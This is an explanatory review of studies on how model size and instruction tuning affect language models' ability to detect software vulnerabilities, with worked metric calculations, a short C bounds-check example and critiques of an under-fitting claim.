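# Model Size and Instruction Tuning in Vulnerability Detection by Language Models

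## What the models are asked to do and how they are scored

Vulnerability detection is the search for software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Older tools do part of this work through static analysis, which examines code without running it, or dynamic analysis, which runs the program and observes its behavior, for instance on random inputs. Language models are a newer addition, and *LLMs in Software Security* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys 58 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used them to detect vulnerabilities.

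A model's parameter count is the number of weights it learned in training, so a 7B model has seven billion. Researchers have asked whether models with more parameters find more flaws, and whether extra training on labelled examples of vulnerable code helps or harms the larger ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*, Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025) concluded that size was not the decisive factor. They also reported that such training can leave large models under-fitted, meaning they fail to learn even their training examples. The strength of that claim depends on the models' task and the score the researchers used, because a model that is only guessing can still do reasonably well on one score.

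### A vulnerability in four lines of C

The C function below stores a value in an array, a block of memory with a fixed number of slots.

```c
void set_score(int *scores, int count, int i, int value) {
    if (i < count)
        scores[i] = value;
}
```

C numbers the slots from 0 to `count - 1`. The check stops an index that is too large but lets a negative one through, and with `i` at -5 the program writes into whatever memory lies before the array. The fix adds one condition:

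```c
    if (i >= 0 && i < count)
```

MITRE's *CWE-129* illustrates the same mistake with a function that reads from an array. An out-of-bounds write is more dangerous. It may crash the program, and according to MITRE's *CWE-787*, it sometimes lets an attacker overwrite control data, such as return addresses, and run their own code.

Those two labels come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of mistake maintained by the American organisation MITRE. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one vulnerability in one product. For example, Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library, is CVE-2021-44228. Software vendors, open-source projects and other authorised bodies assign the numbers. Staff at the US National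 Vulnerability Database then attach a CWE type to many of the records, as NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes.

The difference between a weakness and a vulnerability matters for testing. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a weakness is a vulnerability only if someone can exploit it to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Whether `set_score` qualifies therefore depends on who chooses `i`. If every caller passes a number that the program has already checked, the missing condition is sloppy but harmless. The function's own code doesn't show whether every caller does this.

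Most test sets draw on CVE records. Their builders find the code change that fixed each vulnerability, then label the function before the change as vulnerable and the function after it as clean, though some of these labels are wrong. The two versions form a patch pair.

### Function, line and repository

In function-level detection, the model sees one function on its own and answers yes or no to whether it is vulnerable. Sheng and colleagues found that most research stays at this level. In line-level detection, the model is given a function already known to be vulnerable and identifies the lines at fault. Shu and colleagues used the lines that each fix removed or replaced as the correct answers, so they dropped functions whose fixes only added lines. Under this rule, the correct answer for `set_score` would be the line with the `if`, not the line where the damage happens.

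Repository-level detection gives the model a whole project, with no suspicious function picked out beforehand. The evidence may lie in several files, along a long chain of function calls. Only at this level can a model look up which code calls `set_score` and with what arguments. But this level is by far the hardest to build a test for, and the survey by Sheng and colleagues found few studies that tried.

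### Prompting and two kinds of instruction tuning

In zero-shot prompting, the model gets an instruction and the code, but no labelled examples. Shu and colleagues told it to answer only with 1 for a vulnerable function or 0 for a clean one. Few-shot prompting adds labelled examples before the question. For each new function, Shu and colleagues used a text-matching method to pick three examples from the training data.

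Instruction tuning trains the model further, whereas zero-shot and few-shot prompting leave its weights unchanged. For the function-level task, Shu and colleagues turned all 16,126 of their training functions into examples containing the zero-shot instruction, the function and the correct digit, and trained the models to produce that digit. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. A tuned model still needs a prompt, which can be zero-shot or few-shot, so one model can have four scores on the same test, two before tuning and two after.

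In its older and broader sense, instruction tuning means training a model on many kinds of written instructions so that it will follow new ones. Developers train most chat models this way and usually sell or release the result as an "instruct" model. Shu and colleagues justify their method partly by citing Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who found that training on diverse instructions helps models with unfamiliar tasks. That finding gives only weak support to the method of Shu and colleagues, which trains a model on sixteen thousand copies of nearly the same instruction, each with a one-digit answer, to improve it at one familiar task. Below, "instruction tuning" means this narrow training on labelled vulnerability examples, and "instruct model" means a model with the general training. Many experiments apply instruction tuning to instruct models.

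### The scores

Every yes-or-no test sorts its items into four groups. True positives (TP) are vulnerable functions the model flags, and false negatives (FN) are vulnerable functions it misses. False positives (FP) are clean functions it flags, and true negatives (TN) are clean functions it does not flag. The usual scores are ratios of these counts.

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | Share of answers that are right |
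| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of vulnerable functions that the model flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flags that are right |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of clean functions that the model flags |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| MCC | (TP×TN − FP×FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] | Correlation between answers and truth, from −1 to 1 |

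F1 is the most popular of these metrics in the field and the most misleading on a balanced test. The function-level test set of Shu and colleagues has 2,026 functions, of which 1,019 (50.3%) are vulnerable and 1,007 are clean. The next table gives the expected scores on that set for five hypothetical classifiers. Shu and colleagues report the first two as baselines, and the scores for the other three are calculated.

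| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.503 | 0.669 | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.497 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0 |
| Right on 60% of each class | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.600 | 0.601 | 0.20 |
| Right on 70% of each class | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.700 | 0.701 | 0.40 |

The first three classifiers do not analyze the code, yet their F1 scores range from 0 to 0.669. The fourth has modest skill but scores lower than the one that flags everything as vulnerable. Ranking models by F1 would therefore favor whichever one labels code vulnerable most often.

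This happens because the F1 formula leaves out true negatives. Chicco and Jurman (2020) raise this objection in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, and add that F1 changes when the two classes swap names, while MCC stays the same. MCC is high only when a classifier does well on both classes. It is undefined for a classifier that flags everything, because the formula gives 0/0. Chicco and Jurman give such a classifier a score of 0, the expected score of a coin toss, by replacing the zero counts with a very small number and taking the limit as that number approaches zero.

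Flagging every item as vulnerable can earn a misleadingly high F1, depending on the share of items that are vulnerable. If that share is *p*, the F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is 0.669 when 50.3% of items are vulnerable but only 0.052 in the line-level test of Shu and colleagues, where 2.7% of lines are vulnerable. Accuracy is useless in that test because a classifier that flags no lines scores 97.3%.

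Because vulnerabilities are rare, a detector with a decent score can also raise mostly false alarms. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset called PrimeVul, whose test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 clean ones. The classifier in the last row of the table, which is right 70% of the time on either class, would flag about 8,050 of these functions, and only about 6% of the flags would be correct. The paper therefore proposes another score, the share of vulnerabilities a detector misses when its threshold is set to keep the false positive rate at 0.5% or less. On an older dataset, CodeBERT, a small model for code, had an F1 of 63% but missed 82% of the vulnerabilities under that limit.

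Patch pairs are a stricter test still, because the two versions are nearly the same text and a model cannot succeed by recognising code that merely looks risky. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) says a model should "flag the vulnerable version and clear the patched one". Ding and colleagues count four outcomes: both labels right, both versions called vulnerable, both called clean, and the labels reversed. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs with both labels right. Flagging everything scores 0, and guessing at random on each version separately scores 25% at best. After training on PrimeVul, the 7B model StarCoder2 scored 97.0% accuracy on the full test set but 2.3% pairwise accuracy. It called both versions clean in 88% of pairs.

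The 25% figure for random guessing holds only if the model sees one version at a time. *TREAT* (2025), a test suite for code models, shows both versions together and asks for a pair of labels. A model that assumes exactly one of the two is vulnerable can then reach 50% by guessing, so pairwise scores from the two set-ups are not comparable.

### How much of a difference is noise

A different sample of functions would have given each model a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for this uncertainty. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With *p* near 0.5 and *n* = 2,026, the standard error is 0.0111, which gives an interval of about ±2.2 percentage points. An accuracy of 51.5% on this test is therefore hard to distinguish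 from the 50% expected from random guessing.

If two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times that of a single model's score. The interval is then about ±3.1 points, so a 2-point lead for a 70B model over a 7B one would be weak evidence that the larger model is better.

Two models tested on the same functions seldom err independently, because some functions are harder for both. Miller recommends a paired analysis, which uses the difference between the models' scores on each item. If the standard errors are equal and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the difference shrinks from ±3.1 to ±2.2. The correlation can also be negative, as when one model flags nearly everything and the other nearly nothing, so that they are right on opposite functions. The interval is then wider than ±3.1. Determining which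 case applies requires the individual predictions, which a table of averages does not contain.

The formulas so far treat functions as independent draws, but functions from the same project or code change are related. If a model tends to get related functions all right or all wrong, the true uncertainty is larger than the formulas suggest. Miller found it three times as large on one reading-comprehension test. Patch pairs can have the opposite effect, because a model that gives both versions the same answer is always right on exactly one of them. None of this covers randomness in training, where a second run with the same data can produce a somewhat different model.

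Studies of size usually compare more than two models, and each additional comparison is another chance to mistake noise for a real difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that *K* models make *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so five models make ten. Published results rarely account for any of this. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for testing such differences, observes that the evaluation literature has largely reported scores without error bars, so readers often have to calculate margins such as ±2.2 and ±3.1 by hand.

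### Why anyone expected size to help

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. Their prediction error, called the loss, falls so regularly as developers increase parameters, training data and computation together that laboratories use the trend to plan models they have not yet built. Larger models have also tended to write better code, so it was reasonable to expect them to be better at finding flaws in it.

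The training loss is an average over all the text the model is trained on, and very little of that text depends on whether someone forgot a check such as `i >= 0`. A model can therefore become much better at predicting code overall without getting much better at noticing that a check is missing. A larger model also still lacks any information left out of the test, such as which code calls the function.

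Early results gave this expectation little support. Ding and colleagues trained five open models, ranging from 60 million to 7 billion parameters, on PrimeVul. A model with 125 million parameters had the best F1, 21.4%, while the two 7B models scored 18.1% and 19.6%. Pairwise accuracy rose from 1.1% for the smallest model to 3.0% for one of the 7B models, but that is still far below what random guessing would score. The models also differed in design, and the small ones trained for ten passes over the data while the large ones trained for four, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone. GPT-4, which Ding and colleagues list at over 100 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on the pairs, even when they prompted it to reason step by step. That test was in 2024, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

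## The 7B-to-70B comparison behind the under-fitting claim

Shu and colleagues tuned three open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters and two closed ones, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. At function level, only the closed models clearly exceeded 50% accuracy. The researchers suspected that the open models were too weak to begin with and that larger versions would do better, so they repeated the experiment with 70B versions of two of them, Code Llama and Llama 3.

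The project's first paper, *A Preliminary Study of Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection* (2025), did not include the 7B-to-70B comparison and did not tune the large models. The comparison and the under-fitting claim appeared in a longer preprint, *Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection* (2025), and the April 2026 journal version repeats them.

### The set-up

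The functions come from REEF, a collection of 30,987 patches for 4,466 CVEs from 2016 to 2023, in C, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python. Shu and colleagues removed the comments, which can reveal a flaw, and split the functions at random within each language. The function-level task has 16,126 functions for training and 2,026 for testing, while the line-level task has 6,513 and 810.

They also dropped every function longer than 512 tokens (the units in which a model reads text), because the older, smaller models in the study could not process longer inputs. Code Llama and Llama 3 can, so this may have removed functions on which a larger model would have outperformed a smaller one. One possible sign of this is that the functions only GPT-4o classified correctly had a median length of 135.5 tokens, against 96 for those that only CodeT5P, a small code model, got right. *MulVuln* (2025),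 which introduces another detection method, uses the same processed data, so it has the same limit.

For the line-level task, Shu and colleagues found that models could not reliably tell lines apart by line breaks, so they began each line with a line-number tag. They then asked the models for the numbers and text of the lines most likely to be at fault.

For each combination of prompt and tuning, the paper gives one score per model, without error bars.

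### Function-level accuracy

The differences in this table are in percentage points, the 70B model minus the smaller one.

| Condition | Code Llama 7B | Code Llama 70B | Difference | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.4877 | 0.5089 | +2.1 | 0.5005 | 0.4956 | −0.5 |
| Few-shot | 0.4763 | 0.4931 | +1.7 | 0.4299 | 0.4659 | +3.6 |
| Tuned, zero-shot | 0.4783 | 0.5035 | +2.5 | 0.5192 | 0.5079 | −1.1 |
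| Tuned, few-shot | 0.5094 | 0.4941 | −1.5 | 0.4946 | 0.5093 | +1.5 |

If the two models' errors are independent, a difference has to exceed about 3.1 points to stand out from sampling error. Only the +3.6 for Llama 3 with few-shot prompts does, and both sizes scored below chance in that condition, the 70B model by less than the 8B model. If the table's eight comparisons were independent, at least one difference that large would turn up by luck about 16% of the time.

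A paired analysis could narrow the margin to about 2.2 points, and Code Llama's gain of 2.5 points would then also exceed it. But a rise from just under 48% to just over 50% is of no use for finding vulnerabilities.

Size did change how often the models called a function vulnerable. The next table gives the zero-shot results in more detail. The share of functions flagged is calculated from recall and the false positive rate.

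| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Share flagged | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 0.916 | 0.945 | 93% | −0.059 |
| Code Llama 70B | 0.736 | 0.721 | 73% | 0.017 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.502 | 0.501 | 50% | 0.001 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.773 | 0.786 | 78% | −0.015 |
| Code Llama 7B, tuned | 0.510 | 0.553 | 53% | −0.043 |
| Code Llama 70B, tuned | 0.534 | 0.527 | 53% | 0.007 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.535 | 0.497 | 52% | 0.038 |
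| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.630 | 0.616 | 62% | 0.015 |

Without tuning, Code Llama 7B flagged nearly everything, and the 70B version flagged about three functions in four. Recall and the false positive rate fell together, so the larger model was hardly any better at telling vulnerable functions from clean ones. In Llama 3, the larger model flagged many more functions than the smaller one, again with no gain in discrimination. Judged by recall alone, the larger model would seem worse in Code Llama and better in Llama 3. F1 is just as misleading, because Code Llama 7B has the highest F1 of any model and condition in the function-level comparison (0.643) but one of the lowest accuracies.

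### Whether the function-level scores show under-fitting

From these results, Shu and colleagues concluded that "instruction tuning can lead to under-fitting problems when there are too many parameters". They don't say which numbers they based this on. The best support is in the few-shot rows, where tuning helped the smaller model more in both families. It raised Code Llama's accuracy by 3.3 points at 7B and 0.1 at 70B, and Llama 3's by 6.5 points at 8B and 4.3 at 70B.

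Neither gap is good evidence for the under-fitting claim. Comparing two gains involves four scores, each with sampling error, so the margin of error is about ±4.4 points if the errors are independent. The small models also started further below chance, so they had more room to improve. The pattern nearly disappears with zero-shot prompts. Tuning lowered Code Llama's score by 0.9 points at 7B and 0.5 at 70B, and raised Llama 3's by 1.9 points at 8B and 1.2 at 70B.

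After tuning, all eight scores lie between 47.8% and 51.9%, which is within sampling error of guessing. If a chance-level score after tuning is a sign of under-fitting, then the 7B and 8B models under-fitted as badly as the 70B ones, and the number of parameters doesn't explain the problem. The task could be learned, since CodeT5P, with fewer than 0.3 billion parameters, reached 60.4% after training on the same functions, and GPT-4o reached 72.0% with tuning and few-shot prompts. However, Shu and colleagues trained CodeT5P differently. They updated all of its weights and added a component that outputs a probability, whereas they trained the open large models through LoRA to write a digit.

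A more basic problem is that test scores can't establish under-fitting, which is a failure to fit the training examples. A model that memorised the labels of all 16,126 training functions but learned nothing that carried over to new code would have over-fitted. It would score about 50% on the test, and so would an under-fitted model that had learned nothing. Distinguishing the two requires the error on the training set, which the paper doesn't report.

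The one visible effect of tuning on the open models was to bring the share of test functions they flagged as vulnerable closer to the share of vulnerable functions in the training data, which is about half. Before tuning, they flagged between 50% and 93% of the test functions, depending on the model and prompt. Afterwards they flagged between 49% and 63%. The models may have learned roughly how often functions are vulnerable, but little about how to tell which ones are.

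Scores this close to chance also make any effect of size hard to see, because a larger model's advantage might only appear on a test that the smaller one can partly do. Shu and colleagues built a second test that might have shown such an advantage, with 1,019 vulnerable functions and 5,032 clean ones that had not been through a security fix. Code Llama and Llama 3, tuned and with few-shot prompts, each had an MCC of about 0.11 on it, which is weak but higher than any score from either family on the balanced test. The results for this second test don't include a 70B model.

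### Line-level F1

The line-level scores vary much more. Differences are again the 70B model minus the smaller one.

| Condition | Code Llama 7B | Code Llama 70B | Difference | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.2254 | 0.1596 | −0.066 | 0.2720 | 0.3025 | +0.031 |
| Few-shot | 0.3257 | 0.2267 | −0.099 | 0.2822 | 0.5214 | +0.239 |
| Tuned, zero-shot | 0.2042 | 0.2400 | +0.036 | 0.2371 | 0.2613 | +0.024 |
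| Tuned, few-shot | 0.2022 | 0.2934 | +0.091 | 0.2442 | 0.5231 | +0.279 |

Tuning had better results on the 70B models than on the 7B and 8B models, whereas the 70B models should have gained least if tuning failed mainly on models with too many parameters. Tuning lowered F1 in all four comparisons for the 7B and 8B models, but in only one of four for the 70B models. The exception was Llama 3 70B with zero-shot prompts, which fell from 0.3025 to 0.2613. Code Llama 70B improved from 0.1596 to 0.2400 with zero-shot prompts and from 0.2267 to 0.2934 with few-shot prompts. Llama 3 70B with few-shot prompts scored 0.52 with and without tuning.

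Shu and colleagues noted that tuning helps larger models more at line level. Their advice to tune large models with care is about function-level detection. The claim that large models under-fit therefore rests on the function-level task, where no tuned model did better than guessing. The line-level results, which do show measurable differences, are evidence against it.

Line-level F1 changes of 0.02 to 0.04 could be noise, because the test has roughly 2,500 vulnerable lines in 810 functions and a model's errors within one function are probably related. Three of the four losses among the small models and the one loss at 70B are in this range. The fourth small-model loss is larger. Code Llama 7B with few-shot prompts fell by 0.12, partly because it flagged many more lines after tuning. It went from flagging about 0.9 lines for every vulnerable line to flagging about five, and only 12% of those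 later flags were correct.

Even 12% makes it look better than it is, because the share of vulnerable lines in this test is probably much higher than the paper's baseline scores imply. Those scores correspond to 2.7% of lines being vulnerable, but Shu and colleagues count 25,161 vulnerable lines and 150,607 clean ones in the whole line-level dataset, which is 14.3% vulnerable. Padding probably explains the difference. For the small code models, they represented each function with up to 113 lines, although the average function in the dataset has about 22. If the scoring gives every test function 113 slots, it counts tens of thousands of empty slots as clean lines. There would then be 91,530 slots in all, and the 2,500 vulnerable lines would make up 2.7% of them.

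F1 leaves out true negatives, so the padding doesn't change the models' F1 scores, but it does lower the baseline they are compared with. Flagging every real line and no empty slots would give an F1 of about 0.25, while the paper's flag-everything baseline scores 0.052. Eight of the sixteen scores in the table are below 0.25, though a score below that level doesn't prove that a model has no skill. With zero-shot prompts, Code Llama 70B flagged few lines but was right about 20% of them, compared with the 14.3% expected from picking real lines at random. Only Code Llama 7B after tuning did worse than random picking. On this reading, the clearest harm from tuning in the comparison was to one of the small models.

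### Llama 3 with examples in the prompt

One large effect of size remains with few-shot prompts, where Llama 3 scored 0.28 at 8B and 0.52 at 70B. Tuning barely changed this gap. The 70B score without tuning is slightly above GPT-3.5-Turbo's 0.51 in the same condition.

The two sizes used the examples differently. The 8B model flagged 4.3 lines for every vulnerable one and caught 75% of the vulnerable lines, but only 17% of its flags were right. The 70B model flagged about one line for every vulnerable one. It caught 52% of the vulnerable lines, and 52% of its flags were right. A security team that wants to miss as few vulnerable lines as possible might still prefer the 8B model, though if the padding calculation is right, the team would have to read well over half of the code to check the flags.

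Code Llama doesn't show the same large gain from 7B to 70B under the same few-shot prompts. Without tuning, its 70B version did worse than its 7B version under both prompts, by 0.07 and 0.10. The 70B version led only after tuning, and much of that lead came from the 7B version getting worse.

Llama 3's gain also might not hold on newer code. Without examples, the untuned 70B model scored only 0.30, so most of its advantage depends on the three labelled functions in the prompt. When Shu and colleagues tested tuned GPT-4o on vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025, its few-shot line-level F1 was 0.35, compared with 0.66 on the original test. Its zero-shot F1 on the newer vulnerabilities was 0.34, so the examples no longer helped much. They did not test Llama 3 on the newer set, but its 0.52 may likewise depend on the original dataset containing examples that closely resemble the test functions.

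### The missing training details

The paper does not report the training loss, learning rate, LoRA rank (which sets the size of the matrices LoRA adds) or number of epochs (passes through the training data) for any of the open models. It refers readers to a public replication package on GitHub for further implementation details, but its argument for under-fitting cites no training records.

A poor choice of these settings can stop a model of any size from learning. Shu and colleagues say the implementation for the 70B models was consistent with that for the smaller ones. If this means they used the same rank and learning rate throughout, a setting that suited a 7B model may have suited a 70B one badly. The setting would then have caused the under-fitting, and a different one might fix it. Shu and colleagues partly acknowledge this by recommending careful choice of hyper-parameters, such as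 the number of LoRA adapters, for larger models, but they report no experiment that varies any of them.

Hardware may have added another difference between the model sizes. Shu and colleagues ran everything on two A800 graphics processors, which have at most 160 GB of memory between them. The weights of a 70B model take up about 140 GB at the usual 16 bits each, and training needs much more memory on top of that. The researchers may have stored the large models at lower precision or moved part of the work to the computer's main memory, but the paper doesn't report whether they did either.

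Reporting these details takes a sentence or two. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) tuned 4B, 8B and 32B models on vulnerability data and reports a LoRA rank of 16, a learning rate of 0.0002 and a batch size of 64 for all of them. It also lists the parts of the network to which it applied LoRA. The same settings may not suit every size, but readers can see what was held constant and test an alternative.

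### A 671B reasoning model

Shu and colleagues also tried two reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. One was DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The other was Alibaba's QwQ-plus, whose size is not public. Both received the same zero-shot prompts as the other models.

At function level, DeepSeek-R1 had an accuracy of 0.5217 and an MCC of 0.04. That accuracy is about as high as guessing could plausibly reach on 2,026 functions. QwQ-plus had an accuracy of 0.5346 and an MCC of 0.07. Shu and colleagues call these accuracies "significantly higher" than those of the other models and then, in the next paragraph, "not significantly better", without reporting a statistical test. The second description fits DeepSeek-R1 better, since its accuracy was 2.1 points above Llama 3 8B's. At line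 level, DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of 0.2746, almost the same as Llama 3 8B's 0.2720 and below Llama 3 70B's 0.3025.

DeepSeek-R1's score is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the model differs from the Llama models in developer, design and training as well as parameter count. Shu and colleagues did not tune it, so it has no bearing on under-fitting. It does show that a model with far more parameters and step-by-step reasoning could still score close to chance on single functions from this dataset.

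Shu and colleagues conclude that size is not the decisive factor in vulnerability detection. That conclusion is fair for function-level detection, and perhaps understated, since no increase in size took an open model clearly above chance. It is harder to accept for Llama 3 at line level, where moving from 8B to 70B raised few-shot F1 by 0.24 without tuning and 0.28 with it. The largest effect of tuning on any of these four models was Code Llama 7B's loss of 0.12, about half of Llama 3's gain from size without tuning. Shu and colleagues attribute the contrast with Code Llama to differences in tokenizer and training data, but they ran no experiment to separate those from size.

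## Detection by prompting alone at different model sizes

Without tuning, the models that Shu and colleagues compared were no better than chance at identifying vulnerable functions, whether they had 7 billion or 70 billion parameters. That comparison covers two model families and one dataset. Studies that prompted more families at several sizes have had less uniform results. In models from 2023 and early 2024, size mostly changed how often a model called code vulnerable. Larger models are better at naming flaws deliberately planted in a file. In at least one newer family, Qwen3, they are also somewhat better at telling a vulnerable function from its fixed version.

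### A size test with ten models

Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *To Err Is Machine*, tested 14 models on SVEN, a dataset of 386 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their fixed versions. They chose SVEN because its builders checked the labels by hand, and about 94% are right. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on vulnerable functions and the accuracy on fixed ones, so guessing scores 50%. They tried seven kinds of prompt, and no model scored above 55% with any of them.

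The size comparison covered ten models in four groups: Llama 2 at 7B and 13B; Code Llama at 7B, 13B and 34B; DeepSeek-Coder at 1.3B, 6.7B and 33B; and Mistral 7B with Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model of about 45 billion parameters from the same company. Balanced accuracy did not correlate with size (R² = 0.02, p = 0.72).

Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. At that sample size, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. An R² of 0.02 means a correlation of about 0.14, and if it was positive, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.7. A test like this would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about seven times in ten. Pooling the families can also hide a trend within one of them, because the families differ from each other, and no family has more than three models.

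The test is better evidence against a large gain from model size. Since no model got above 55%, even a perfect correlation between size and accuracy would have meant a gain of only a few points over guessing. A gain this small is unusual. On a set of school mathematics problems, Mixtral scored 58% and the smaller Mistral 7B scored 37%. On common-sense questions, they scored 87% and 63%. In vulnerability detection, the two scored 51.9% and 51.4%.

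Steenhoek and colleagues also read 300 responses in which a model had called a function vulnerable and explained why. The most common error was misreading a check on array bounds or null pointers, the kind of check that `set_score` gets wrong. This happened in 80 of the 159 explanations that dealt with such a check, often because the model overlooked one that was there. Errors about strings, arithmetic and pointers were rarer, at 6% to 10% of the relevant explanations. Error rates were similar at every model size, although the larger models followed prompts better and did not confuse the worked examples with the question.

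They then used a static analysis tool to point out the null checks to the models. Three models made fewer errors about the checks, but their detection scores barely improved. Steenhoek and colleagues suspect the models still couldn't reason about how the variables related to each other. The 300 responses came from the 100 shortest functions in the dataset and included only "vulnerable" verdicts, so they provide little evidence about why models miss flaws, or about long functions, where a larger model might have more of an advantage.

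### Whole files in Java and C

Lin and Mohaisen (2025), in *From Large to Mammoth*, tested more model families, with sizes up to 70B parameters, and gave the models whole files. They count 21 models, but five are copies of others at a different precision, so 16 are distinct.

The first test used 140 vulnerable Java files and no clean ones. The score was the share of files a model called vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Google's Gemma 2B scored highest, at 78.6%, while GPT-4 scored 37.9%. Gemma 2B also gave a clear answer on 78.6% of the files, so every clear answer it gave was "vulnerable". Llama 2 70B scored 70.0%, calling 98 files vulnerable and only one safe.

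A second test added the fixed version of each file. Lin and Mohaisen report precision, recall and F1 for this test, and the other figures in this table are calculated from those. They counted an unclear answer as wrong whether the file was vulnerable or fixed, so accuracy can fall far below 50%.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
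| Llama 2 13B | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Code Llama 34B | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Code Llama 70B | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

A classifier that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.67 and an accuracy of 0.50. None of these models reaches that F1, and only Code Llama 7B beats that accuracy, by two files out of 280. Size has no consistent effect on the scores. Llama 2 has almost the same results at 7B and 70B, with a dip in recall at 13B, while Llama 3 nearly stops flagging files at 70B. CodeGemma 7B, a version of Gemma trained further on code, has the highest accuracy in the study, at 61%, but a lower F1 than Gemma 7B, which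 has an accuracy of 44%.

Scores were lower still on 200 C and C++ files. Llama 2 had an F1 of 0.22 at 7B, 0.08 at 13B and 0.23 at 70B, and Llama 3 fell from 0.21 at 8B to zero at 70B. By the same calculation as above, Llama 2 70B was right on 27 of the 200 files. Random guessing would have been right on about 100, so unclear answers probably account for many of the errors. These results depend as much on whether a model can read a long file and reply in the required form as on whether it can find a flaw.

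### Context window and quantization

A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. Lin and Mohaisen ran most models with a window of 2,048 tokens and again with the largest window each supports. They found that a larger window helped much more consistently than a larger model. For example, Llama 2 7B flagged 46% of the vulnerable Java files with 2,048 tokens and 69% with 4,096.

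Much of that gain came from the models giving a clear answer more often. Llama 2 7B gave one on 46% of the files with the small window and 71% with the large one, and nearly all of those answers were "vulnerable" both times. Llama 3 70B gave clear answers on 48% of the files with the small window and 93% with the large one, but flagged 3% both times. The window does matter, because a model can't find a flaw in code it hasn't read. But Lin and Mohaisen compared windows only on vulnerable files, so their comparison can't distinguish better detection from more frequent flagging.

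The window also distorts one of the size comparisons in the table. Code Llama 70B had a window of 2,048 tokens, compared with 16,384 for the two smaller versions. When all three were limited to 2,048 tokens, the share of vulnerable files they flagged rose with size, from 2% to 9% to 39%. Under the same limit, Llama 3's share fell from 13% at 8B to 3% at 70B.

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Lin and Mohaisen ran most models at about 5 bits per weight and also ran five small ones at 16 bits. On the Java files, the higher precision raised F1 from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemma 2B and from 0.54 to 0.58 for Gemma 7B. It lowered F1 from 0.56 to 0.48 for CodeGemma and from 0.28 to 0.23 for Phi-3, and hardly changed it for Phi-2. With 280 files, the sampling error on an accuracy is about ±6 points, so some of these changes may be noise. Every open model above 7B ran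 only in quantized form, so the results don't show whether quantization lowered the large models' scores.

### Where larger models did better

Two studies from 2025 found that larger models did better. In *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced a training method called FineSec and first tested several models without it. They asked each model to list the vulnerabilities in real code from the CVEfixes dataset. Among the Llama models, the 8B version detected the most, followed by the 3B and then the 1B. The paper shows individual scores only in a chart and reports around 50% accuracy for most models.

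This doesn't contradict Lin and Mohaisen, whose Llama models all had at least 7 billion parameters. A 1B model may be too weak to follow code that an 8B model can follow, while a further increase to 70B adds little. Size didn't determine the ranking across families either, since Mistral 7B did better than GPT-4o.

Wei and colleagues also measured how much the type of code matters. GPT-4o scored 90.7% on Juliet, a synthetic test suite, and 53.3% on CVEfixes. Juliet's builders generated its programs automatically from known flaw patterns, so the same mistake recurs in similar form, with little other code around it. In real projects, the mistake is surrounded by code that does other things, and the relevant context may be in another function.

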